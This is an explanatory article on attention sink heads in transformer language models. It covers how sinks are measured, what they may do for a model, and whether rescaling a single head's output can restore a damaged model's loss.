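# Attention sink heads in transformers, and whether rescaling a single head recovers model behaviour

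## What are an attention sink, a sink head and a loss gap?

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of the attention in a transformer language model regardless of what it means. Transformers, the neural networks behind almost all current language models, process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, which are components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In many models, a large share of the heads put most of their attention on the first token, which is often only a marker for the start of the text. A sink head is a head that puts most of its attention on the first token, on average over a stated set of inputs.

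Sink heads appear to do little, yet some models fail badly when the sink disappears, so it is hard to guess how much any one sink head matters. Suppose compression or further training has damaged a model, and the output of one sink head is now too large or too small. Multiplying that output by a single number is about the simplest repair possible. Whether it restores the model's behaviour depends on what the head was adding before the damage and how later layers use it.

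### How one head works

A transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP (a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately), which all add their output vectors to the stream. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) write the stream at any depth as the token's initial vector plus the sum of everything the layers have added so far. A later component can therefore undo an earlier addition only by adding its opposite.

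Before a head reads the stream, a normalization step (LayerNorm or RMSNorm) divides the vector by a measure of its own size. Call the result at position $i$ $x_i$. The head multiplies $x_i$ by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

The query stands for what position $i$ is looking for, the key for what a position offers to a search, and the value for what it passes on if the search finds it. The head takes the dot product of $q_i$ with the key of every position $j$ up to and including $i$ (a mask blocks later positions) and divides it by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the length of the query vector. The softmax function then turns these scores into attention weights:

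$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

The division makes the weights at each position sum to one. For example, scores of 4, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. A standard head therefore cannot give zero attention to everything, and many explanations of attention sinks start from this constraint.

Finally the head adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, and an output projection $W_O^{(h)}$ maps the sum back to the width of the residual stream. The head output of head $h$ at position $i$ is

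$$o_i^{(h)} = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O^{(h)}$$

and the layer adds $\sum_h o_i^{(h)}$ to the stream. Papers usually write this last step for all heads at once: they join the weighted sums end to end and multiply the long vector by one big matrix. Cutting that matrix into one block of rows per head gives the same result, and it shows that each head has an output of its own, which one can measure or multiply separately. Some studies measure the weighted sum before the projection instead. The two sizes can differ a good deal, since $W_O^{(h)}$ may stretch some directions and shrink others.

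A large attention weight does not guarantee a large output. The head multiplies each token's value vector by its attention weight and sums the results, so it can put 95% of its attention on one token and still output almost nothing if that token's value vector is short.

### The sink score and the sink rate

The standard measure comes from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For an input of $T$ tokens, the sink score of a head is the average weight that all positions give to the first token:

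$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{i1}$$

The sink rate of a model is the share of its heads, across all layers, whose score exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$. Gu and colleagues use $\varepsilon = 0.3$. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the best threshold, and they wanted one that was strict but not very sensitive to input length. To keep comparisons fair, they also fix the input length at 64 tokens.

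This example uses a made-up head and the five tokens "The / river / was / cold / .". Each row below gives the attention weights from one position.

| From | The | river | was | cold | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | | | | |
| river | 0.70 | 0.30 | | | |
| was | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 | | |
| cold | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | |
| . | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The first column sums to 3.50, so the head's score is 3.50 / 5 = 0.70, which is well above the threshold. A second head with 1.00, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 in its first column scores 0.28, which is just below it.

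The score depends on the length of the input. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight of 1 always enters the average, and no head can score below 0.20 on a five-token input. A head that spreads its attention evenly would have a first column of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, which averages 0.46, so it would count as a sink head even though it favours no token. On a 64-token input, the same head would score only 0.07. Sink rates from inputs of different lengths are therefore hard to compare, and Gu and colleagues found that the rate tends to fall as inputs grow longer.

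A head that scores 0.35 also counts towards the sink rate, even though it puts most of its attention on other tokens. The score measures only how much attention a token receives. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, also requires that the token carry little information, since a head may have good reason to attend heavily to a token that matters.

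### How common sink heads are

Park, Choi and Lee (2026), in *ValueDiff*, measured eleven open-weight models on 20 prompts at a length of 2,048 tokens. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, had earlier applied a much stricter threshold of 0.8 to Meta's Llama 3.1 family. Some of the results:

| Model | Threshold | Sink rate | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
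| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 80% | Park and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 46% | Barbero and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.8 | 78% | Barbero and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.3 | 55% | Park and colleagues |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.3 | 27% | Park and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.3 | 3% | Park and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.3 | 1.5% | Park and colleagues |

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so a rate of 80% means about 820 of them are sink heads. Most heads in Llama models are therefore sink heads, but some newer designs have almost none.

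These percentages are less precise than they seem. Gu and colleagues, using 64-token inputs, got 99% for the closely related Llama 3 8B. For Qwen3-4B, Park and colleagues measured 55% across the whole model, while *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) excludes the first layer and reports 70% at a threshold of 0.3 and 61% at 0.4. The percentage also varies with training. When Sun and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters from scratch, 46% of its heads were sink heads after 100 billion tokens and 63% in a run with 200 billion.

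The near-zero figure for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, is harder to interpret than the others. In half of its layers, each position can see only the most recent 128 tokens, and *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) warns that the architecture of such layers forces attention to the first token to zero once that token has left the window. In a 2,048-token input, only the first 128 positions can see the first token, so a head in one of these layers cannot score above 128 / 2,048, or about 0.06, whatever it has learned. The other half of the layers has no such limit and still has few sink heads, since 3% of all heads is at most 6% of the heads in that half. But GPT-OSS also gives every head a learned number that takes part in the softmax alongside the real tokens and can absorb attention weight. Its heads may well use this number as a sink, which the sink rate would miss because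 the number is not a token.

### Where the name comes from

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory use grows with the length of the conversation. Keeping only the most recent tokens limits the memory needed, but this approach failed as soon as the first few tokens dropped out. With Llama-2-13B, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 5,158, compared with 5.40 when the first four tokens were kept as well. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks worked almost as well as keeping the originals, so their position mattered far more than their meaning. The paper's solution, StreamingLLM, permanently keeps the first four tokens along with a sliding window of the most recent ones.

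*How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, a first-person account from MIT Han Lab published in August 2025, traces the word "sink" to graph theory, where it means a node with incoming edges but no outgoing ones. The pattern had been described earlier under other names. Barbero and colleagues cite 2019 work that called it "null attention" and studies of BERT, an earlier language model, that used "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing. "No-op" is still used, and here it means a head's near-zero contribution at a position where it has nothing useful to add.

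### Ablation, patching and rescaling

To find out what a head contributes, researchers change its output and observe how the model's behaviour changes. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines this as computing everything before the chosen component as usual, setting the component's output to some value $a$, and computing the rest of the model from there. This definition covers every version of the method, and the versions differ in how they choose $a$.

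In ablation, $a$ is meant to delete the component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning to the later layers. Resample ablation inserts the output the component produced on another input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for lost components, cautions that zero ablation typically puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. It also cautions that resample ablation is quite different from mean ablation, because it averages the effects of many separate insertions instead of inserting one average output.

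Activation patching copies a component's output from one run into another, usually between runs with different inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of saving a component's output on "The Louvre is in", pasting it into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and checking whether the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris. For a damaged model, one can instead run the intact and damaged models on the same input and copy the component's output from the intact model into the damaged one. The terms "patching" and "ablation" overlap. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats patching as one kind of ablation and uses "resample ablation" as a synonym for it.

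Copying a component's intact output into a damaged run tests whether that component is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying its damaged output into an intact run tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. For example, if a behaviour needs two heads and both are broken, restoring only one does not bring the behaviour back, even though breaking either one in an intact model ruins it.

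Rescaling multiplies the head's own output by a number $\lambda$, the rescaling factor, so that $a = \lambda\, o_i^{(h)}$. A factor of 1 leaves the output unchanged, and a factor of 0 is zero ablation. Any positive factor scales the vector's length without changing its direction.

### The loss gap and the recovered fraction

Researchers usually measure the effect of these interventions by the model's loss on ordinary text, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all positions. A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3.00 means that the geometric mean of these probabilities is about 5%, and a loss of 3.50 means that it is about 3%.

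The loss gap is the loss of the damaged or altered model minus the loss of a reference model on the same data. The reference is normally the intact model. The recovered fraction is the share of the gap that an intervention closes:

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{damaged}} - L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{damaged}} - L_{\text{reference}}}$$

If the reference loss is 3.00, the damaged loss is 3.50, and rescaling a head brings the loss to 3.48, then the gap is 0.50, the intervention closes 0.02 of it, and the recovered fraction is 0.02 / 0.50 = 4%. Other interpretability work normalizes effects in a similar way. The software library *reward-lens* (2026), for models that score answers by how much people would like them, divides the effect of a patch by the original difference between two answers' scores, so 1.0 means the patch removes the whole preference.

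The recovered fraction can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. If the intervention raises the loss to 3.55, the fraction is −10%. If the loss falls to 2.95, the fraction is 110%, and the altered model predicts this text better than the reference does. Some of the damage may still remain, because the intervention may have improved something the damage didn't affect. The fraction also depends slightly on the unit, so the same 4% computed from losses becomes 5% when computed from perplexities.

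The recovered fraction is nearly useless when the gap is small. Suppose the damaged loss is 3.02 instead of 3.50, and that the choice of test text moves the measured loss after the intervention by 0.01 in either direction. This noise would shift the recovered fraction by 2 percentage points with the original gap of 0.50, but by 50 points with the gap of 0.02, so an intervention that does nothing could appear to recover half the damage. Noise in the other two losses makes this worse because it also changes the denominator. A recovered fraction is therefore of little use without the size of the gap in loss units and an estimate of how much the gap varies between samples of text.

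## What do sink heads do for the model?

The most widely discussed explanation is that a sink lets a head do nothing. Other researchers describe sinks as gates, as constant biases, as protection against tokens becoming too alike, or as a way to set the scale of everything else. These accounts overlap considerably because several describe the same arithmetic. They differ on how much a head still adds to the residual stream while it attends to the sink, and this amount matters a lot for what rescaling the head can do.

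### Adding nothing

A standard head has to attend to something, but it adds almost nothing to the output if it attends to a token whose value vector is close to zero. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors in Llama 3 8B are much shorter than those of other tokens. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern across several models, and that setting the first token's value vector to exactly zero barely reduces performance.

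Barbero and colleagues examined one head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the start marker. In their example sentence, the start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. The head therefore changes the residual stream a lot after an apostrophe and very little elsewhere.

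How short does the sink's value vector have to be? Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, derive a limit. Suppose that at certain positions a head gives at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention to sink $s$, that its output there is no longer than $\delta$, and that no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. Then

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

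The other tokens share at most $\varepsilon$ of the attention, so together they contribute a vector no longer than $\varepsilon V_{\max}$. If the sink's own contribution were longer than $\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}$, the other tokens could not cancel enough of it to keep the output within $\delta$. Dividing by the sink's attention weight, which is at least $1-\varepsilon$, gives the bound. For example, take a longest value vector of 10 and an output of at most 0.1. With 95% of the attention on the sink, the sink's value vector can be at most 0.63 long. With 99.9%, the limit falls to 0.11. (All the lengths must come from the same side of the output projection.)

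The bound starts from a head already known to have a small output. It does not show that a head with 95% of its attention on the sink has a small output, since an ordinary value vector at the sink would make the output large.

Training experiments suggest that models learn sinks with short value vectors because these make it easy to keep the sink's effect on the output small. Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters outside the word embeddings, and gave every head an extra learned key whose value vector they fixed at zero. The extra key became the sink in 73% of heads, and the first token stopped being a sink altogether. The validation loss was 3.72, compared with 3.73 for the standard model. When they repeated the training with the value vector fixed at a length of 1, the extra key was still the sink in 70% of heads. The share fell to 44% at a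 length of 5 and to 1.5% at a length of 20, where the first token became a sink again in 26% of heads. The loss stayed at 3.71 or 3.72 throughout.

Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, changed the training objective. Their models, with about a million parameters each, had to retrieve a value hidden in filler text. The first token received 31.6% of attention when the loss covered every position, but 4.9% when it covered only the final answer. This fits the no-op account, because a loss that ignores most positions gives little penalty for adding something useless at them. The evidence is limited, however. With the full loss, the three training runs gave 46%, 9% and 41%, and the models barely learned the task. They retrieved the right value about a third of the time, while picking at random from the values in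 the text would have been right a quarter of the time.

### A task that requires a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a softmax model cannot solve one simple task without a sink. Each input begins with a start token, followed by ordinary tokens and exactly one trigger token at a random position among them. All tokens except the start token carry random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens after the start token, up to and including the trigger. It must output zero at every other position.

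The main theorem concerns a model with a single softmax attention layer and no MLP. It says that for any small $\varepsilon$ and $p$ there is an error level low enough that every model reaching it has, with probability at least $1-p$,

$$a_{i1} \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

at all non-trigger positions $i$. In other words, a model that solves the task well enough must put nearly all its attention on the start token whenever it has to stay silent.

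The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a model nearly solves the task but, at some silent position, keeps a fixed share of its attention on ordinary tokens. Its output there must be close to zero whatever the random content is, so the value matrix must map many different ordinary tokens to nearly zero. But the model needs the content of these same tokens to compute the average at the trigger. If two inputs differ only in one such token, their correct averages differ but the model's outputs are nearly identical, so at least one output is wrong.

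The theorem assumes that each token's content is drawn independently from a continuous distribution with bounded density, and it measures error as the worst case over all inputs and positions. For models with several attention layers, Ran-Milo proves only that at least one layer has a sink at one or more silent positions. The argument extends beyond softmax to any attention whose weights always sum to at least some positive constant and in which an extra token never raises the weight of an existing one. ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero and does not force the weights to sum to one, solves the task exactly with no attention on the start token.

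Real language models face less strict requirements. A small unwanted output may do no harm, and another component can cancel it. So although one kind of behaviour provably requires a sink under softmax, we can't infer from the proof how many of a real model's sink heads behave this way.

What sinks do for a model seems to matter more than how the model builds them. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced the sink in GPT-2-style models to three interacting parts, and found that architectures lacking any one of them still develop sinks.

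### The sink as a gate

A sink head need not be silent all the time. To see why, split its output into the sink's part and everything else. Let $b = v_1 W_O^{(h)}$ be the first token's value vector after the output projection, and let

$$c_i = \sum_{j=2}^{i} \frac{a_{ij}}{1-a_{i1}}\, v_j W_O^{(h)}$$

be the average of the other tokens' projected value vectors. The division by $1-a_{i1}$ makes the remaining weights sum to one, so $c_i$ is what the head would output if the first token were not there. The head output is then exactly

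$$o_i^{(h)} = a_{i1}\, b + (1-a_{i1})\, c_i$$

When $b$ is close to zero, the first term disappears:

$$o_i^{(h)} \approx (1-a_{i1})\, c_i$$

Fu and colleagues derive this result and call $1-a_{i1}$ an implicit gate. It runs from 0, where the head adds nothing, to 1, where it adds the full average of the other tokens. They also show that it has the same form as the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which engineers often use for explicit gates. Writing $s_{ij}$ for the attention scores before the softmax,

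$$1-a_{i1} = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_{j=2}^{i} e^{s_{ij}} - s_{i1}\Big)$$

The gate opens when the other tokens' scores are high compared with the sink's. In the earlier example, the sink has a score of 4 and two other tokens have scores of 1 and 0, so the gate is 0.064 and the head produces about 6% of its full output. If the next position has a score of 7 in place of the 1, the gate rises to 0.953 and the head produces about 95% of its full output.

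The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B switches in this way within a sentence. Ran-Milo also cites a head in Llama 2 7B that Guo and colleagues described in 2024. That head switches by type of text, attending to various tokens in computer code and to the first token in Wikipedia articles.

A head's sink score is an average over all these positions, so heads that behave differently can have the same score. A head with a score of 0.9 may give 90% of its attention to the sink at every position, or it may give nearly all of its attention to the sink at nine positions out of ten and almost none at the tenth. Fu and colleagues measure each head's contribution by its average gate, and they find that some heads stay consistently open while many others stay nearly shut. But the average gate doesn't capture the length of $c_i$. A head with a small average gate can still matter a great deal if it opens at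 the right position and adds a long vector.

### The sink as a constant

If $b$ is not close to zero, the term $a_{i1} b$ remains, and a head that attends mostly to the sink adds nearly the same vector at every position. In a language model, this vector can carry very little information about the text, because the first token can attend only to itself and later tokens cannot affect its value vector. If every text opens with the same start marker, $b$ is the same for every text.

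Sinks in image models can do more, because every token can attend to every other. Fesser and colleagues distinguish "no-op" sinks from "broadcast" sinks, which add a shared vector to many tokens. They found both in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers that treat image patches as tokens. The no-op sinks were mostly in the early and middle layers and had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while the broadcast sinks were deeper and had value vectors of ordinary length.

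They then changed the sinks' value vectors and measured how much the model's final representations changed. Setting the value to zero had little effect for no-op sinks and a large effect for broadcast sinks. Inserting an ordinary token's value disrupted both. Replacing a broadcast sink's value with the same head's average sink value, or with its sink value from another image, had a much smaller effect than using an ordinary token's value. So even in image models, where a sink could gather information about the whole picture, the vector it adds seems to be largely the same across images.

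Evidence from language models suggests that heads don't use sinks mainly to add a constant vector. If they did, giving each head its own learned constant should have made sinks less common, but when Gu and colleagues tried this in their small models, the sink rate barely changed, from 18.2% to 17.5%. The loss was also 3.72 whether the extra key learned its own value vector or had that vector fixed at zero. Fu and colleagues similarly found that zeroing the first token's value does almost no harm.

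Even a short value vector can make up most of a quiet head's output. If the sink's value vector is a fifth of the ordinary length and receives 95% of the attention, it contributes 0.19 of an ordinary length, while all the other tokens together contribute at most 0.05. The head's output is small, but most of it is the constant contribution from the sink. The approximation $(1-a_{i1})c_i$ works well only if $a_{i1}b$ is much shorter than $(1-a_{i1})c_i$, which is a stricter condition than $b$ being short. Many heads that are treated as no-ops may not meet it at positions where $a_{i1}$ is close to 1.

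### Keeping tokens distinct

Each attention head mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. With enough layers or a long enough text, repeated mixing can make the representations of different tokens nearly identical, so that later layers can no longer tell the tokens apart. Barbero and colleagues call this over-mixing and argue that the sinks in many quiet heads together limit it.

To measure mixing, they ask how much a small change to token $i$ at the input affects token $j$ after $L$ layers. If $r_j^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream at position $j$ after layer $\ell$, they show that

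$$\left\|\frac{\partial r_j^{(L)}}{\partial r_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar a^{(1)}\, \bar a^{(2)} \cdots \bar a^{(L)}$$

Here $C$ limits how much any layer can magnify a change. Each path runs from $i$ to $j$ in one step per layer, and each step either moves to a later position or stays in place. Each $\bar a$ is based on the attention weight for that step, summed over heads, plus a residual stream term when the path stays in place.

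Attention to the first token lowers this bound. No later token can affect the first token, so attention to it cannot pass a change in one ordinary token on to another. The effect compounds over layers, so if sinks cut the attention between ordinary tokens to a tenth, a path with three such steps contributes a thousandth as much to the sum.

Barbero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 7B by changing one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best". The effect of the change stayed fairly contained when the start marker was present, but spread much further through the layers and positions when it was removed. Removing it also made the attention patterns of the heads they plotted much smoother. The account predicts these results, but removing the start marker may also disturb the model in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing.

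The account also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. The share of sink heads rises from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 78% in the 405-billion-parameter version, which supports the prediction about size, and Barbero and colleagues' own training runs with different text lengths support the one about text length. Gu and colleagues compared five model families and saw a clear increase with size only in Pythia. But they used a lower threshold and much shorter inputs, and the Llama models they measured this way were already above 90%, which left little room for an increase. Gu and colleagues' small models developed sinks only when each position could attend far enough back, which also fits the prediction about text length.

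Adding a constant is compatible with this account. Fesser and colleagues point out that adding exactly the same vector to every token leaves the differences between tokens unchanged. Tokens become more alike because of the content $c_i$ that heads copy from one token to another, and the gate keeps that content small.

### Setting the scale of the other terms

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, see sinks as one case of a more general mechanism they call outlier-driven rescaling. In a normalization such as softmax, one very large term shrinks all the others. In the example with scores of 4, 1 and 0, raising the sink's score to 5 cuts the other two weights from 0.047 and 0.017 to 0.018 and 0.007. The ratio between them stays the same, so the head still gives the same token more weight but adds less of both, which is the gating effect described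 earlier.

RMSNorm has a similar effect on the residual stream. It divides the whole vector by the square root of the average squared coordinate, so one large coordinate shrinks the others. In (1, 1, 1, 10), for example, the first three coordinates shrink to about 0.2. Qiu and colleagues found that models have a few fixed coordinates that are large at almost every position, which they call residual sinks. Massive activations, by contrast, occur mostly at the first token. In one of their models, coordinate 304 was persistently large, and the learned weight that multiplies it right after the normalization was as low as 0.004, while most such weights were near 1. The coordinate therefore shrinks all the others but contributes very little to the output itself, much as an attention sink takes a large attention weight but has a short value vector.

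They tested the idea by training models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. The standard model reached a loss of 1.964. When they replaced RMSNorm with a function that treats each coordinate separately, so that a large coordinate could no longer shrink the others, training failed at the usual learning rate. At the one lower rate that worked, the loss was 2.216. They also tried capping the values in the standard model's residual stream. Training failed with a cap of 100 or less, and a cap of 1,000 gave a loss of 1.970. But when each attention layer had an explicit gate, training was stable even with a cap of 10, and the loss was 1.960, compared with 1.957 without the cap.

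The gated result is the most informative one for attention sinks. A cap also removes the massive activations that help create sinks, so heads in a standard model lose their way to reduce their own output. An explicit gate restores that ability, and training becomes stable again. The smallest differences in loss deserve less weight, because a gap of 0.003 could easily be chance variation between training runs. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain why this kind of rescaling helps training.

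### Models with another way to stay silent

If heads use sinks mainly to reduce their output, giving them another way to do so should make sinks disappear. Researchers have tried three main designs.

Sigmoid attention applies a sigmoid to each score separately and doesn't divide by the total, so all the weights can be small at once. Gu and colleagues found that this cut the sink rate in their small models from 18% to 0.4%. When they divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, making them add up to one again, the rate rose to 30%. This is some of the clearest evidence that the sum-to-one constraint causes sinks, because the two versions differ in nothing else. The small sigmoid model had a slightly lower loss than the softmax one, but at a billion parameters the sigmoid model's loss was higher (3.10 against 3.07).

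OpenAI's gpt-oss models keep the softmax but add a learned number $z$ for each head to the denominator:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{z} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

This number is a learned sink logit (a logit is a score before the softmax). *Heads of Security* (2026) describes how the model discards the weight that goes to $z$ without rescaling the rest, so the real tokens' weights can sum to much less than one. The sink contributes exactly zero, and the gate formula is exact. The number also stays available throughout the layers with a 128-token window. Qiu and colleagues found that gpt-oss has no massive activations and no attention sinks on real tokens, but it does have residual sinks.

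*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a less complete result with the same design. The learned number absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but in others the first token remained the main sink, and MiniMax left the feature out of its final model. The first token may have remained a sink because $z$ is the same at every position, while a sink token's score also depends on the query. A head can use the first token to shut off its output for particular queries, which a fixed number cannot do as directly. This can't be the whole explanation, since gpt-oss has the same limitation but very few first-token sinks.

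Gated attention, the third design, multiplies each head's output by an explicit gate, which is a sigmoid of a learned function of the current token. In 2025, Zihan Qiu and colleagues tested it on a model with 15 billion parameters. Rizwan and colleagues report that in those tests, a separate gate for each head reduced the attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, while one gate shared by all heads reduced it only to 30.1%. That difference makes sense if different heads need to be switched off at different positions.

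| Change | Model size | Measure | Before | After | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid attention | 60 million | Sink rate | 18.2% | 0.4% | Gu and colleagues |
| Sigmoid attention | 1 billion | Sink rate | 45.1% | 2.5% | Gu and colleagues |
| Extra key, value fixed at zero | 60 million | Sink rate | 18.2% | 0.0% | Gu and colleagues |
| One gate per head | 15 billion | Attention on first token | 46.7% | 4.8% | Rizwan and colleagues |
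| One gate for all heads | 15 billion | Attention on first token | 46.7% | 30.1% | Rizwan and colleagues |
| Gated attention | 1 million | Attention on first token | 31.6% | 26.1% | Rizwan and colleagues |

The last row comes from Rizwan and colleagues' own experiment, which they call inconclusive because the difference is much smaller than the variation between training runs. The gates in their small models also stayed mostly open, averaging 0.69 compared with 0.12 in the 15-billion-parameter model, so they did not give the heads a new way to output almost nothing.

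Even when gating works, it doesn't always remove sinks. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compares gated and ungated models after inserting an end-of-text token at various points in the input. The inserted token became the strongest sink in 88% to 95% of tests without gating and in 71% to 99% with it. Gating reduced the attention this sink received by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4 but mostly left the sink in the same place.

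When Fesser and colleagues trained vision transformers with gates, no-op sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. A gate replaces no-op sinks because it can shrink a head's output, but it cannot supply a shared vector that the head doesn't already produce. The same shift may not happen in language models, where a first-token sink has much less information to share.

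None of these designs clearly harmed the models, and some helped a little. In Qiu and colleagues' 2026 experiments, gated attention lowered the loss from 1.964 to 1.957. Fu and colleagues suggest that models improve because they no longer need the first token to act as the sink. That role requires most queries to point close to the first token's key and the keys of other tokens to stay away from it, which leaves less room for queries and keys to tell the other tokens apart. On this view, sinks are a workaround that softmax makes necessary, and a model with a better way to silence its heads can do without most of them.

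### What the accounts predict for a rescaled head

Most of these accounts are compatible. A no-op is what a gate does when it is shut, the over-mixing account describes the combined effect of many nearly shut gates, and outlier-driven rescaling in attention is the gate described from the side of the softmax. The constant is a separate matter, because it depends on the size of $b$. With a rescaling factor $\lambda$, the head's output becomes

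$$\lambda\, o_i^{(h)} = \lambda\, a_{i1}\, b + \lambda\,(1-a_{i1})\, c_i$$

If a head is always silent, both terms are close to zero, so doubling or halving them changes almost nothing. Rescaling such a head cannot repair a damaged model, however large its sink score is.

For a head that acts as a gate, rescaling mainly affects the positions where the gate is open. In the example with gates of 0.064 and 0.953, doubling the output adds about 15 times more at the active position than at the silent one, if $c_i$ has the same length at both. The effect on the average loss can still be small. If the head is active at one position in fifty, and rescaling lowers the loss there by 0.5, the average loss falls by 0.01.

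If the constant dominates, rescaling adds nearly the same vector, $(\lambda-1)b$, at almost every position. The loss could then change across the whole text, including places where the head has no obvious function. This is the clearest difference from the gate account, and it can be tested by measuring the change in loss separately at open and shut positions.

The over-mixing account concerns the total mixing across many heads. A larger $\lambda$ lets more content flow between tokens through the rescaled head, but one head among a thousand should rarely change the total noticeably. Under the rescaling account, a single head could matter more if it wrote heavily into a large coordinate that sets the scale of the residual stream, because changing its output would also change how later layers read everything else. Qiu and colleagues note that these large coordinates come mostly from the MLPs,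 so this is probably uncommon.

Whether rescaling can repair a head depends as much on the kind of damage as on the kind of head. If damage halves the head's output everywhere, $\lambda = 2$ repairs it exactly. If damage instead raises the sink's score from 4 to 5, the gate falls from 0.064 to 0.024 at the silent position and from 0.953 to 0.881 at the active position. Restoring the first would take a factor of 2.6 and restoring the second a factor of only 1.08, so no single $\lambda$ restores both. Using 2.6 would make the active output more than twice as large as it should be. The same problem arises if damage shortens $b$ but leaves $c_i$ intact, because $\lambda$ multiplies both.

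## How can a head's output be compared with the value it would need?

A head's output can be too large or too small only relative to a target. Several common measurements show how much a head adds, which helps find heads that add very little, but without a target they can't show whether that amount is wrong. Choosing a rescaling factor also requires defining the output the head would need.

### Measurements without a target

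The most direct measurement is the length (norm) of the head output, averaged over all $T$ positions:

$$n^{(h)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big\|o_i^{(h)}\big\|$$

*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses this average as a head's contribution value, taking the output before the projection. It then sets the output to zero to measure the head's causal effect. The second step is necessary because the length of a vector may not reflect how much later layers use it.

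Raw lengths are hard to compare between layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, a value vector of length 1.0 may be the longest in the first layer and the shortest in the last, according to Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*. They therefore divide each head's average by the mean for all $H$ heads in its layer:

$$r^{(h)} = \frac{n^{(h)}}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{g=1}^{H} n^{(g)}}$$

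A head with a relative norm of 0.1 adds vectors a tenth as long as the average head in its layer.

The sink score and the length of the value vectors are less direct, since they describe what goes into the output. Before the projection, they limit its length:

$$\Big\|\sum_{j} a_{ij} v_j\Big\| \le \sum_{j} a_{ij}\,\|v_j\|$$

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses this inequality to explain no-ops. It studies diffusion language models, which refine many positions of a text at once.

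The inequality gives only an upper limit on the length of the head's output. If two value vectors of length 1 point in opposite directions and each gets half the attention, the output is zero, although the limit is 1. A head can therefore produce little or no output without a sink or short value vectors, and only measuring the output itself will show this.

### Which score finds inactive heads?

In a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared twelve scores for finding heads that a model can do without. The table lists six of them, and the other six are the same scores divided by the layer average.

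| Score | A head counts as possibly inactive if |
|---|---|
| Average weight on the first token | it is above a threshold |
| Average entropy of the attention weights | it is low, so attention goes to few tokens |
| Length of the first token's value vector | it is short |
| Average length of all value vectors | it is short |
| Output length at the last token | it is short |
| Average output length | it is short |

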